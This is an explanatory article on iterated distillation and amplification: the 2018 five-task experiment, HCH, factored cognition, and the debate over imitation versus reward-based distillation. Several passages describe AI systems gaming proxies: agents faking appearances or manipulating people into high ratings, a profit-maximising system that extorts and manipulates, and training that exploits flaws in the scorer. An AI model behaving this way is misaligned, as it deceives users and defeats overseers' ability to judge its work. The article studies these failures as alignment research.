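# Iterated distillation and amplification: the case for giving it priority and the experiments that test it

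## What is iterated distillation and amplification, and what problem is it for?

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a proposal for training AI systems to do work that people can neither do nor judge themselves. A person answers a hard question with help from several copies of the current model, each handling part of it. Researchers then train a new model to produce the same answer directly, without help, and the person uses copies of the new model to help answer harder questions. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI when the main paper on the method appeared in 2018, developed IDA as a contribution to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He started from the problem that a learning system improves only if something scores its attempts, and nobody knows how to score many of the tasks people most want help with.

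### Where the score comes from

Machine learning researchers call this score the training signal. It may be a label, which is a correct answer to compare with the model's own, or a reward, which is a number for how well an attempt went. Machine learning theory mostly assumes that a signal is available, but "in reality the training signal has to come from somewhere" (OpenAI, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, 2018).

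*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by who or what can supply the training signal, meaning the examples or feedback a model learns from. A program can supply it for some tasks. For example, a computer can easily check who won a game of Go or whether a list of numbers is in order, and can repeat the check millions of times. Where no program will do, a person often can, either by performing the task (labelling a photograph, steering a robot) or by judging the model's attempts. A passenger can usually tell whether someone is driving well, even though nobody has a formula for it. Most machine learning practice in 2018 relied on one of these two sources.

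For other tasks neither source is available. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of setting economic policy, advancing the frontier of science and managing the security of a large computer network. They call such work "beyond human scale" because a single person can't do it or take in enough of what the system observes to judge whether it is doing well. One could in principle wait for results, such as economic growth several years later, but learning from feedback that slow would take far too long.

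One example is the choice between two designs for a public transit system. Researchers could train a model to imitate human judges' verdicts, but those verdicts may be far from the best possible. They could instead train a model to predict how transit systems fare over the long run, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive. A person can, however, break the comparison into smaller questions, such as which design is more useful, which costs more in total, and what might go wrong with each. These questions can be broken down further. Usefulness depends on which routes and groups of riders a design serves badly, likely usage, capacity at the bottlenecks, and how often the service fails. Cost includes construction, maintenance, disruption during construction, and interest on the debt.

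Putting the pieces back together requires value judgements, such as how much money reliability is worth or which risks a city should accept. Christiano and colleagues hope that the model will learn to make these judgements through the same process that makes it competent. In most alternatives, somebody first writes down the goal and then trains a capable system to maximise it.

### Why an easier measure is dangerous

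When nobody can score a task, people usually score something related to it instead. A company that wants its product to benefit society in the long run can't measure that, so it asks users how satisfied they are. This may be a perfectly reasonable measure, but it becomes a problem when a training process searches for whatever behaviour produces the highest score.

The proxy can be thought of as what people want plus an error. Among ordinary products the errors are modest, and satisfied users are mostly users the product has served well. But a search through an enormous range of behaviours for the highest score will favour a large error as readily as a large benefit, and if misleading users is easier than helping them, the search will tend to find behaviours that mislead. In the satisfaction example, Christiano and colleagues describe an agent that maintains fraudulent appearances or manipulates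 people into giving high ratings. They treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. More powerful optimisation generally widens the gap between the proxy and what people want, so better learning algorithms don't solve the problem.

This worry is still current. Van Roy's (2025) university lecture notes, *Reward Learning*, introduce the subject with the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food, water and daughter as a result. Researchers now call this kind of failure reward hacking.

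Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), a summary of Christiano's scheme, describes a spectrum of ways to train an AI personal assistant. At one end, the trainer rewards the assistant according to how pleased the user is with the eventual consequences of its actions. The assistant can then find strategies no human assistant would have found, but it is optimising a proxy, and even an almost correct proxy could have a disastrous optimum. At the other end, the trainer has the assistant copy a human expert, or rewards each small step that looks sensible to a person. This greatly reduces the risk, though not to zero, but it also greatly limits what the assistant can do. Cotra presents IDA as an attempt to escape this trade-off by getting from narrow imitators of people to a system far more capable than any person, even if only the imitators are safe to train.

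### One question through one cycle

In iterated distillation and amplification, the *overseer* is the person, or in some experiments a program standing in for a person, who splits a task up and combines the answers. *Decomposition* is the splitting, which means finding subquestions whose answers help to answer the original question. *Amplification* means making a system more capable by letting the overseer call several copies of a model on parts of a task. *Distillation* means training one model to produce in a single call what the amplified system produced in many. The term comes from an older technique, in which engineers train a small neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a large one.

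*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) illustrates the cycle with multiplication. Suppose a model can add, multiply single-digit numbers and multiply by ten, but can't yet answer 8 × 17. In the amplification step, the overseer splits 17 into 10 and 7, asks one copy of the model for 8 × 10 and another for 8 × 7, and adds their answers, 80 and 56, to get 136. In the distillation step, the researchers train the model on this question and answer, along with many others like it, until it answers 136 without splitting the problem.

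The model can now give products of this size directly, so the overseer can use them to work out larger ones. After further rounds, the overseer can compute 384 × 19 with two calls to the model, for 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and one addition. Without the distillation steps, the overseer would have to break every subproblem down to the times tables, and the number of calls can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

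Evans and colleagues offer this as an aid to intuition and had not built it. They also point out that it would fail for large integers, because a small neural network can't learn to multiply them in a single call even when trained on correct answers. In IDA the network has to learn from its own answers, which is harder. In general, no training method can compress an exponentially large tree of calls into one call. The hope is that one call can approximate the tree well, much as Go programs play well without playing perfectly.

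Multiplication is also an unusual example because a program could check the answers, so nobody needs IDA for it. IDA is intended for tasks more like network security. OpenAI suggests that a person could split "defend a collection of servers and routers" into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways the two might interact. After enough splitting, the questions become small, such as whether a line in a log file looks suspicious. OpenAI states that this assumes people can identify the parts of any piece of the task they are given and can do the smallest pieces unaided.

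The splitting does not have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues argue that if ten copies working together do only 10 per cent better than one copy alone, their joint answer still gives the single copy something to learn from. The multiplication example used imitation for the distillation step, but researchers can instead have the amplified system score the new model's attempts and train the model to earn a high score.

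### The resemblance to AlphaZero

The idea of a program that improves by imitating a slower, stronger version of itself predates 2018. Researchers call the general technique *expert iteration*. A search guided by a model finds better moves than the model would choose on its own, researchers train the model on those moves, and the improved model then guides a better search. The best-known programs trained this way are DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) and AlphaZero, which extended the approach to chess and shogi.

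Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) uses AlphaGo Zero to explain how IDA works. From a board position, AlphaGo Zero computes probabilities for the next move and an estimate of who will win. It then runs 1,600 steps of tree search, using both to look ahead along promising lines of play, and picks its move from the result. Training adjusts the move probabilities to predict what the search will choose. As the predictions improve, so does the search, which gives training a better target. In IDA's terms, the search is the amplification step and the training is the distillation step.

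IDA has no external reward like the result of a Go game, which the rules decide. Charlie Steiner, commenting under the 2019 repost of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, observed that somebody wins a simulated game even if both players move at random, and that this result keeps the learned estimates tied to reality. Christiano and colleagues say that in IDA the notion of a good answer is "only implicit" in the way the overseer combines the answers to subquestions. In the transit design example, if the overseer never asks how disabled passengers will get to the platform, or gives construction cost twice the weight it deserves, no external result will expose the mistake, and the model will learn it as part of what "better design" means.

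Christiano conceded, in a reply to Steiner, that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification and more likely to be stable. He gave this as part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments, which tried the method on five toy problems with the correct answers withheld. But he also sees the method's lack of a reward function as its attraction, because nobody knows where to get one that faithfully tracks what people care about. AlphaGo Zero showed that a system can become very strong by repeatedly applying a procedure that improves its decisions, until the procedure no longer improves them. If someone found a procedure that made a well-intentioned system more capable without changing its intentions, applying it repeatedly would yield a system both powerful and aligned. Letting such a system think for longer might qualify, but Christiano thinks tree search towards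 a simple goal in the real world would not, because it would bring back the proxy problem.

The comparison with Go can also mislead about alignment. AlexMennen (2018) noted in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* that people tend to measure a Go program's success on a single axis, without distinguishing capability from alignment. A personal assistant can be capable without being aligned, so AlphaGo Zero's record is good evidence that this sort of loop can raise capability but rather little evidence that it preserves alignment.

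### The ideal version, and the hypothesis underneath

If the cycle ran without limit and every distillation were perfect, the model would imitate what Christiano calls HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". HCH describes a person who can consult a question-answering machine, where the machine gives exactly the answers that the person would give if they could consult it. The person is then consulting a copy of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. In symbols, if Amplify(*H*, *X*) stands for the person *H* working with copies of a model *X*, HCH satisfies *X* = Amplify(*H*, *X*), so another round of amplification would change nothing. Nobody could build this unlimited tree, but it defines precisely what a person would conclude given unlimited help from copies of themselves. When Christiano proposed HCH, he thought it had plenty of problems and did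 not know whether practical approximations would be either as capable or as faithful to the person's judgement as one would want.

Whether even an ideal tree could do difficult work depends on *factored cognition*, the hypothesis that many workers can do hard thinking together when each sees only a small part of the problem. The non-profit research group Ought made this its main project, and its *Factored Cognition* presents the hypothesis as a thought experiment. With 15 minutes and a computer, you could answer many questions, but not a technical one from a branch of physics you have never heard of. Suppose that during those 15 minutes you could hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each but run so fast that their replies appear at once. If each copy also has 100 assistants, there are 10,000 at the second level and a million at the third. No copy has more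 than 15 minutes, so none can learn the physics as a student would, and any understanding the tree achieves has to pass through the questions and answers.

Ought also cared about small steps because a model can learn from them once they are recorded. In a later tutorial chapter, also called *Factored Cognition*, Ought contrasted "process-based" systems, in which people supervise the individual steps of reasoning, with "outcome-based" systems, in which they supervise only the final result. IDA draws on factored cognition but is not quite the same thing. An overseer who sees most of a problem can also use assistants, and Christiano's 2017 essay allows for amplification in which one model works on a question for longer.

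### How the scheme got its name

Christiano described HCH in January 2016. His essay on AlphaGo Zero, published on 19 October 2017, the day after DeepMind announced the system, used the phrase "iterated capability amplification". The name "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" comes from Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and used it in a guest post summarising the scheme. The post was online by 5 March 2018, when *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra* (habryka, 2018) linked to it from the forum LessWrong. That October, OpenAI presented the paper by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei under the shorter name "iterated amplification", and both names are still in use.

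In July 2019, Evans and colleagues described the paper as the only one that implemented IDA, and they found no published research of this kind on tasks in ordinary language. Ought worked on the human side of the question. According to its own list, Ought presented the factored cognition project in May 2018, built software for splitting questions recursively, ran an experiment in which programmers solved puzzles in relay, and reported in January 2020 on a test of whether people could evaluate an argument one step at a time. By September 2022, it was releasing tools for programs that chain together calls to language models.

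Deep Cogito, a company that trains language models, now also uses the name "iterated distillation and amplification" for a commercial training method meant to make its models more capable. Christiano also wanted the loop to keep models aligned.

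## How does the training loop work, and what did the first experiment show?

In 2018 Christiano and colleagues implemented the loop as an algorithm and tested it on five puzzles, with a hand-written program in place of the overseer. The algorithm trains a single model, *X*, continuously, whereas accounts of the method usually describe separate rounds in which researchers finish training one model before starting on the next. The amplified system uses the current version of *X*, and *X* learns from the amplified system's answers, so the two improve together.

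### Four processes running at once

The amplified system, Amplify(*H*, *X*), consists of the overseer *H* and several copies of *X*. To answer a question *Q*, *H* asks *X* a fixed number of subquestions, reading each answer before asking the next, and then gives a final answer *A*. Each *Q* comes from a distribution *D*, a rule for generating questions at random.

Training *X* takes millions of answers, far more than anyone could ask a person to produce. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second network, *H′*, to imitate *H*. Four processes then run in parallel:

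1. The system draws a question from *D*, *H* answers it with help from *X*, and the system stores a transcript containing the question, each subquestion with *X*'s reply, and the final answer.
2. *H′* trains on the transcripts to predict *H*'s decisions, meaning which subquestion *H* asks next and what final answer *H* gives.
3. The system draws many more questions from *D*, Amplify(*H′*, *X*) answers them, and the system stores each question with its answer.
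4. *X* trains on these pairs to give the answer directly.

*H* does no work beyond the recording. *H′* has an easier task than *X*, because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, so it should need far fewer examples. But it has to keep learning, because *X*'s replies keep changing. Early in training, *X* answers at random, and *H* often gets replies that contradict each other or don't help. In the experiments, *H* then returned a special "?" symbol instead of an answer. Later the replies make sense and *H* uses them. An *H′* trained only on the early transcripts would not have learned to do this.

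*H* also sees very little of the problem. Each puzzle comes with a *context*, such as a table of values or a map of connections between 64 points. *X* reads the whole context, but *H* and *H′* can only look up single facts in it. The paper calls these look-ups "primitive questions", and the system answers them correctly without consulting *X*. These answers bring true information about the puzzle into the training answers, since at the start every other answer *H* receives is noise.

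Evans and colleagues compare the arrangement to a recursive program, which needs a base case (the problems it can solve outright) and a recursive step (a rule for reducing harder problems to easier ones). In their version, a single network learns both, along with the direct answers, so it serves as both *X* and *H′*. Christiano and colleagues also expect that a sufficiently good *X* could take over some of the overseer's work, such as coming up with useful subquestions.

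### A permutation worked by hand

A permutation is a rule that shuffles a set of items. Take the numbers 1 to 5 and a rule σ that sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 4, and 4 back to 1:

1 → 3 → 5 → 2 → 4 → 1

The expression σ⁶(1) means the number you get by starting at 1 and applying the rule six times. Following the arrows gives 3, 5, 2, 4, 1, 3, so the answer is 3.

In the experiment *H* did not count along the arrows. It halved the number of steps, using two identities:

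σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

To find σ⁶(1), *H* asks *X* for σ³(1), and *X* answers 2. *H* then asks for σ³(2), and *X* answers 3, which *H* gives as the final answer. The stored transcript has six entries: the original question, the two subquestions, each followed by *X*'s reply, and *H*'s final answer. *X* later trains on the pair "σ⁶(1) = 3", without the subquestions or their replies.

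This only works if *X* can already cube, that is, apply the rule three times from any starting point. *X* learns to cube from *H* alone, because with k = 1 the identity for odd powers becomes σ(σ(σ(x))), which *H* can work out with three look-ups. *H* can also find squares without *X*, so squares and cubes are the first questions on which the amplified system becomes reliable. Once *X* has learned them, *H* can use it to find the fourth to seventh powers. Those give the eighth to fifteenth, then the sixteenth to thirty-first, and finally the thirty-second to sixty-third, where the task stops. For instance, *H* finds σ¹²(1) by using *X* to get σ⁶(1) = 3 and then σ⁶(3) = 5, so the answer is 5.

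Suppose *X* has not quite mastered cubing and answers that σ³(1) is 4. *H* can't detect the mistake, so it asks for σ³(4), gets the correct answer of 5, and gives 5 as the value of σ⁶(1). *X* then trains on this wrong answer. The error doesn't have to last, because the training answers for cubes come from look-ups and keep correcting *X* towards σ³(1) = 2. Once *X* gets cubes right, new answers for sixth powers are right too. The system discards each stored pair after about ten uses, so the wrong ones soon disappear.

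### Why the tree is one level deep, and why it disappears

*H* could in principle split every subquestion again until only look-ups remained. Without a trained *X*, finding σ⁶³(1) by repeated halving takes 30 subquestions: two 31st powers, four 15th powers, eight 7th powers and sixteen cubes. If *X* can already compute the 31st powers, it takes two subquestions and one look-up. Thirty subquestions would be manageable, but the number grows faster in other tasks. In a list of definitions where each variable may depend on two earlier ones, it can double at every level. Christiano and colleagues say running their decompositions directly as recursive programs would be inefficient for all five tasks.

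They therefore run only one level of decomposition each time, and *X* answers the resulting sub-questions directly. Deeper decomposition is unnecessary because *X* has already learned cubes from look-ups and sixth powers from cubes.

When training ends, the researchers keep *X* and discard the decomposition. *X* is an ordinary network with no recursive structure, and it may reach its answers by a method unrelated to *H*'s. In the example above, five steps return every number to where it started, so six steps have the same result as one. *X* has access to the whole permutation and could learn to exploit such cycles, which *H*'s halving rule does not use. Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important because people can often divide an interesting problem into easier parts, but solving the parts separately may be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole.

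The same freedom makes the finished model harder to supervise. A person could check each step in the transcripts, but *X* produces no steps, and a correct decomposition in training doesn't prove that the network uses anything like it afterwards.

### The experiment on five tasks

Known algorithms can solve all five tasks exactly, but OpenAI wrote that "we pretend we don't know" them. *X* was a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and the researchers trained a new one for each task.

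| Task | Question for *X* | How *H* splits it | Calls to *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does *x* end up after up to 63 applications of σ? | Take half the steps twice, with one more step if the number is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable in a list of definitions such as *x* := 3 or *x* := *f*(*y*, *z*)? | Look up the definition, ask for *y* and *z*, look up *f* | 6,000 |
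| Wildcard search | What do the values of *f* add up to over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern such as 0··1··? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points containing *x*? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps does it take to get from *x* to *y* along one-way links? | Ask for the first point on the route, ask for the distance from there, add one | 24,000 |

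The shortest-path task needs a cleverer decomposition than the table suggests, because *H* has to find the first point on the route and can't break that question into smaller versions of itself. Instead, *H* asks *X* the same question, then gets a second suggestion by either asking *X* again or picking a random neighbour of *x*. *H* checks whether each suggestion is a neighbour of *x*. If only one is, *H* returns it, and if neither is, *H* returns a random neighbour. If both are, *H* asks *X* how far each is from the destination and returns the closer one. An untrained *X* therefore learns first to name a neighbour, and then gradually to name a better one. This means amplification can work by improving a guess as well as by breaking a question into smaller ones.

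Each context was newly generated at random, so *X* could not memorise answers. The maximum puzzle size started at 8 (a permutation of eight items, say) and grew to 64. The researchers raised it by one whenever *X* predicted at least 85 per cent of the amplified system's answers, excluding the "?" replies, which are easy to predict. This test measures agreement with the amplified system, so the decision to move on to harder puzzles did not use true answers either. At any time, about half the puzzles were the current maximum size, and the rest ranged down to 8.

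For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained *X* by ordinary supervised learning on the true answers. They gradually increased the puzzle size for both methods, because neither learns these tasks in reasonable time otherwise. They then tested both versions on puzzles not used in training, a third at size 8, a third at size 64 and the rest in between. The amplified version learned all five tasks, with "at worst a modest slowdown". OpenAI stressed that the aim was to match supervised learning with less information, and that nobody expected to beat it.

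The method needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. Answering one question with Amplify(*H′*, *X*) takes between three and ten calls to *X* and *H′*. The system then trains on the result about ten times, so producing an answer takes roughly as much computation as learning from it. The researchers generated the answers on a separate machine during training, so the doubled computation did not double the training time. They also had *X* read each context once and then answer many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster.

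The methods differed most in how much input they needed from the expert. Supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to *H*, on the order of a thousandth as many. *X* still trained on a huge number of answers, but *H′* and *X* generated them. The experiment shows that a small number of demonstrations of how to split a problem can replace a very large number of solutions, at least where the rule for splitting is simple enough for *H′* to learn quickly. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more demonstrations, since predicting how a person would split up a real problem might require a good language model. They still expect demonstrations to be easier to collect than solutions, reasoning that splitting a problem with *X*'s help is strictly easier than solving it alone.

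The training might not have stabilised, because *X* learns from a target that changes whenever *X* does. To check this on the permutation task, the researchers plotted accuracy separately for each range of powers. *X* was always slightly less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. The amplified system did slightly worse on each range than *X* did on the range below, because it needed several correct replies in a row. For example, if *X* gets 95 per cent of cubes right and its mistakes are independent, both replies needed for a sixth power will be right only about 90 per cent of the time. On these tasks *X* kept improving at each level, so the gaps stayed manageable, though later work on models that train on their own answers has found errors that grow.

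The amplified system called a version of *X* whose internal settings were averaged over roughly the last thousand training batches, rather than the latest version. Early trials suggested that this made training more stable. Programs that learn video games by trial and error similarly take their training targets from a slowly changing copy of the network.

### What the simplifications leave untested

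In the permutation task, the loop provably has only one fixed point. Look-ups determine the squares and cubes, these determine the fourth to seventh powers, and so on up to the sixty-third, so if *X* agreed perfectly with the amplified system on every question, all its answers would be correct. The hand-written *H* implied the correct answers from the beginning, and the experiment tested whether a neural network could learn them in reasonable time without being shown any of them. If a person replaced *H*, *X* would still settle on the answers implied by that person's way of splitting questions and combining answers, but nothing guarantees that those answers would be correct.

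Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", or on whether a network could learn the messy decompositions people would produce. This is the largest gap, because the rest of the method depends on both abilities. OpenAI explained that using real people would have introduced complications, and that tasks beyond human scale were too hard for a prototype.

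They do offer reasons for optimism. Organisations regularly achieve things that no individual could, and a team of copies should be easier to run than a team of people because the copies have no careers or rivalries to manage. The copies can also work one after another, which suits tasks that can't be split into simultaneous parts. But this argument relies on an analogy that is weak in one respect, since people in organisations learn on the job for years, while a copy of *X* starts each subquestion with only its training and instructions.

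All five tasks also have answers that a computer can check. This made the experiment cheap and let the researchers compare *X*'s answers with the correct ones. Without correct answers, the training curves could show only that *X* agreed with the amplified system.

Choosing the practice questions was easier in this experiment than it would be in real use. *D* has to include the questions people care about and every subquestion that *H* might ask, because *X* will be no use on questions it never practised. For permutations, the researchers gave each range of powers an equal share of the questions. If they had drawn the powers evenly from 2 to 63, over half of the questions would have come from the top range and only about 3 per cent would have been the squares and cubes that the rest depend on. They could work out this balance in advance because they had written *H* themselves. Someone training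 a model to compare transit designs would have to foresee subquestions about interest on municipal debt and decide how much practice to devote to them.

Evans and colleagues also point out that because each task had its own network, each *X* only split a problem into others of much the same kind, such as a long route into a shorter one. A real question about transit would lead to questions about engineering, money and what different groups of passengers need. The 2018 results don't show whether one network can learn from so many kinds of decomposition at once.

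The hand-written *H* also never made a mistake in applying its own rules, which could not be expected of a person. With funding from Christiano, Richard Möhn planned to add errors to the overseer and see what happened to them, as he described in *Announcing the Farlamp project*. His first results, in *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, come from a very small network on easy problems. *X* learned to be more reliable than the error-prone system it was imitating. Möhn found this encouraging but warned that experiments this small yield few insights.

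A plausible explanation is that random errors follow no consistent pattern, so a network that learns consistent patterns will partly average them out. It would not average out a mistake the overseer makes every time, because *X* would learn that mistake as part of the pattern. The original code is public, and *usable implementation of ida available* links to a modified version that runs almost out of the box, so others can repeat such tests with little effort.

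### Replacing imitation with a reward

*X* learned by copying answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version "imitative amplification" and describes it as probably the most straightforward use of the loop. The paper's full proposal adds a safeguard: the amplified system also inspects the model from time to time during training.

Imitation was a further simplification. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications one would instead learn a reward function from the amplified system and train *X* to maximise it. Christiano later said that when he describes the scheme, he usually has in mind distillation by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. The 2018 experiment therefore tested a version of the loop that he did not mainly intend to use.

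His reasons are clearest in *Against mimicry*, an essay from his blog on AI control. In its example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 per cent of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot can stack the blocks too, but needs ten seconds. It can also knock them over just as the person does. If training rewards the robot for doing exactly what the person does, its best policy is to knock the blocks over every time, because that matches the person in one trial out of twenty, while stacking slowly never does. The person wants slow, successful stacking, which no demonstration contains.

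IDA would have the same difficulty whenever the amplified system does something that *X* can't reproduce in a single call, which may happen often because the amplified system is supposed to stay more capable than *X*. For example, *X* might be able to produce a short, reasonable analysis but not a long, careful one, and training it to imitate the long one doesn't guarantee that it will produce the short one. If the amplified system scores *X*'s attempts instead, the short analysis can score well even though it looks nothing like the long one.

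William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, wrote out how the scoring could work. *X* proposes an answer *A* to the question *Q*. The amplified system then considers a different question, "How good is answer *A* to question *Q*?", and its reply becomes the reward, *r*(*A*). A standard algorithm called REINFORCE adjusts *X* in proportion to

*r*(*A*) × ∇ log *p*(*A*)

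where *p*(*A*) is the probability that *X* gave to this answer, and ∇ log *p*(*A*) is the change to the network's settings that most quickly makes the answer more likely. A high score produces a large step in that direction and a low score a small one, so over many attempts the well-rated answers crowd out the others. In practice researchers would probably train another network to predict the scores, because running the whole amplified system on every attempt would be expensive. Such a network is known as a reward model.

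William_S was puzzled at first about why a loop like this would keep improving, because learning to choose good moves in a video game does not obviously make a system better at judging moves. His answer was that judging a move involves subquestions, such as which facts about its consequences would be most useful to know. *X* can learn to answer these better too, by earning high scores for useful information, so the judgements improve along with the moves.

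*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) applies the same idea to whole tasks under the name *recursive reward modelling*. One of its examples is training a system to write a novel. Reading and judging the novels would take a person far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. The person uses their reports to decide how good the novel is. Researchers also train the assistants by reward modelling, on tasks that are easier to judge. The paper describes its method as iterated amplification with reward modelling in place of imitation. The method assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it, whereas the 2018 experiment relied on being able to split a question up and combine the answers.

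People disagree about how much the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning matters. William_S argued that, given unlimited computation and perfect distillation, both would arrive at the answer the amplified system rates highest. Two commenters, Wei Dai and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, replied that he had not described imitation. In his version, the system tries many answers and trains *X* on the best-rated one, which Shah regarded as another form of reinforcement learning. A true imitator would copy what the amplified system says, so if that system deliberately limited its search, the imitator would too. William_S answered that the person being imitated is free to search through every possible answer, and that it might be hard to prevent this while keeping the system capable.

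The dispute matters because a search for the highest score can find flaws in whoever does the scoring. Wei Dai pointed out that if the amplified system rates even a few bad answers highly, a long enough training run will eventually produce one of them, reward it, and make it more common. This is the proxy problem again, with the amplified system's judgement as the proxy. William_S agreed, and thought imitation would suffer from it as well. He hoped the amplified system might examine answers more carefully the more of them it had to judge, or might reject many good answers to be sure of catching the bad ones, but he said both ideas still had to be worked out. The 2018 experiment could not have exposed the problem, because *X* was trained only to match the answers it was given and got no reward for *H*'s approval.

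## Why might it deserve priority over other ways of supervising AI?

Ordinary supervised learning solved the 2018 puzzles at least as well as amplification did, so that experiment alone gives nobody a reason to work on IDA rather than something else. The reasons come mostly from essays and interviews of 2016 to 2019, in which Christiano explained what kind of AI he expected and what a safety method would need in order to be useful. Put together, they make an argument with six premises:

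1. Advanced AI may come from kinds of machine learning that already exist, as Christiano argued in 2016.
2. Its most important tasks will lack a usable reward because, as Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2018, they are too complicated for a person to evaluate directly.
3. A safe method must be competitive, meaning about as capable and cheap as the unsafe alternative. Christiano made this a requirement in 2017.
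4. Splitting work among copies of a model raises capability, so developers will want to do it anyway, and a safe method with the same shape will cost little extra. This is the hope behind Christiano's comparison with AlphaGo Zero.
5. Researchers can test parts of the method before the systems it is meant for exist. Christiano supported Ought's experiments with people partly for this reason.
6. Few people work on it. In 2017 Christiano called the area "almost completely empty".

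The claims about machine learning, rewards, competition and copies are reasons to want the method, while those about early testing and the shortage of researchers are reasons to work on it now.

### Advanced AI without new ideas

Christiano calls an AI "prosaic" if it can do what people do but its builders learned nothing fundamentally new about how intelligence works. In November 2016 he put the chance of such an AI at more than 10 per cent. His main evidence was that, over thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required an understanding of how to think.

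Ten per cent is modest, but Christiano had two further reasons for concentrating on prosaic AI. First, whatever people eventually build will probably share many of its techniques, and so some of its problems. Second, prosaic AI is more likely if powerful AI arrives soon, which is when early safety work matters most. He guessed that an hour of alignment work is worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrives within 15 years as if it arrives later.

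A decade on, the premise needs less defence, because the most capable systems are still neural networks trained with a great deal of data and computation. How developers will train them is less certain. In 2016 Christiano thought reinforcement learning was the most likely route to superhuman systems, and he later said that imitation might become the main one. Rohin Shah remarked that developers might train systems in some completely different way, as with the early language model GPT-2, and that it was very hard to predict how IDA would compare. If the dominant technique could not use an overseer's answers or scores, developers could not apply IDA to it.

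Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accept that prosaic AI is possible but think that aligning it is probably infeasible. Christiano replied that it is hard to be confident a problem can't be solved, because that requires ruling out every possible approach. He added that strong evidence of infeasibility would be valuable, because people would then know that they could not catch up on alignment later and would have to agree to hold back.

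AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* gives some of the reasons he is more hopeful than MIRI. One is that many algorithmic problems are either solvable within a hundred years or provably impossible, which inclines him to think AI safety problems are reasonably likely to be easy. This optimism is in tension with a case for priority, because somebody will probably solve an easy problem even if no one prioritizes it. He answers that if alignment is very easy, researchers should be able to find a candidate solution quickly and move on.

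### Tasks that nobody can score

One of Christiano's 2016 examples is an organisation run by software trained by reinforcement learning to maximise profit. Profit is easy to measure, so the training could work very well. A powerful system might sell better and cheaper products, but it might also extort, manipulate and influence government policy. Its shareholders would benefit only while they controlled it, and nobody knows how to replace profit with a reward that represents what they actually want.

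Refusing to use such systems for anything people can't follow would also mean permanently giving up much of what they could do. In 2018 Christiano described an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument no person understands. The operators can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it along with everything else they don't understand. IDA is meant to give them another choice by providing an overseer who, with enough help, can follow the argument.

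Developers usually train language models to behave well using people's ratings of their answers. According to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, this works pretty well for current models but probably won't for superhuman ones, because people won't be able to supervise them reliably.

The premise would fail if a program or an experiment could score most of the important tasks. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of work: work where success means a number goes up, work that resembles normal science, and conceptual work, where people have little way to check a result except by thinking about it. He is fairly optimistic about the scientific kind because humanity has a good record of evaluating science. On that view, IDA is needed mainly for conceptual questions and for value judgements like those in the transit example.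 That is a narrower set than "most important tasks", though it may include the questions on which mistakes would do the most harm.

Carlsmith also points out that trouble with evaluation will slow the automation of many kinds of profitable work, so companies will put a lot of effort into fixing it. This weakens the case for giving IDA priority. He doubts that the companies' efforts remove the need for dedicated work, because evaluation errors elsewhere may matter less than errors in alignment research, and commercial solutions may come too late.

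### Cheap enough for people to use

Anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, as Christiano noted in 2017, so what matters is how much a safe method makes people give up. He wanted the extra cost of alignment to grow more slowly than the cost of the system. If *C* is what the system would cost without alignment and *E* is the extra cost of aligning it, his condition is that

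*E* / (*C* + *E*) → 0

as systems become more powerful. Suppose, for illustration, that the extra cost is the square root of *C*. A system costing 100 units would need another 10 for alignment, about 9 per cent of the total. A system costing 10,000 would need another 100, about 1 per cent.

Christiano has also estimated that a safe system needs to be about 90 per cent as efficient as its unsafe alternatives. Agreements and regulation could make up for a small gap, but probably not a large one.

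The 2018 experiment does badly by either standard. Amplification roughly doubled the computation per question, so *E* was about equal to *C*, and if a method always doubles the computation, the extra computation never falls below half the total. But the comparison with supervised learning is harsh, because supervised learning needs correct answers, and none exist for the tasks IDA is meant for. Reinforcement learning on a fixed reward is a fairer comparison. Shah suspected that Christiano would call IDA plausibly competitive with it, because the additional human effort could be a small fraction of the whole.

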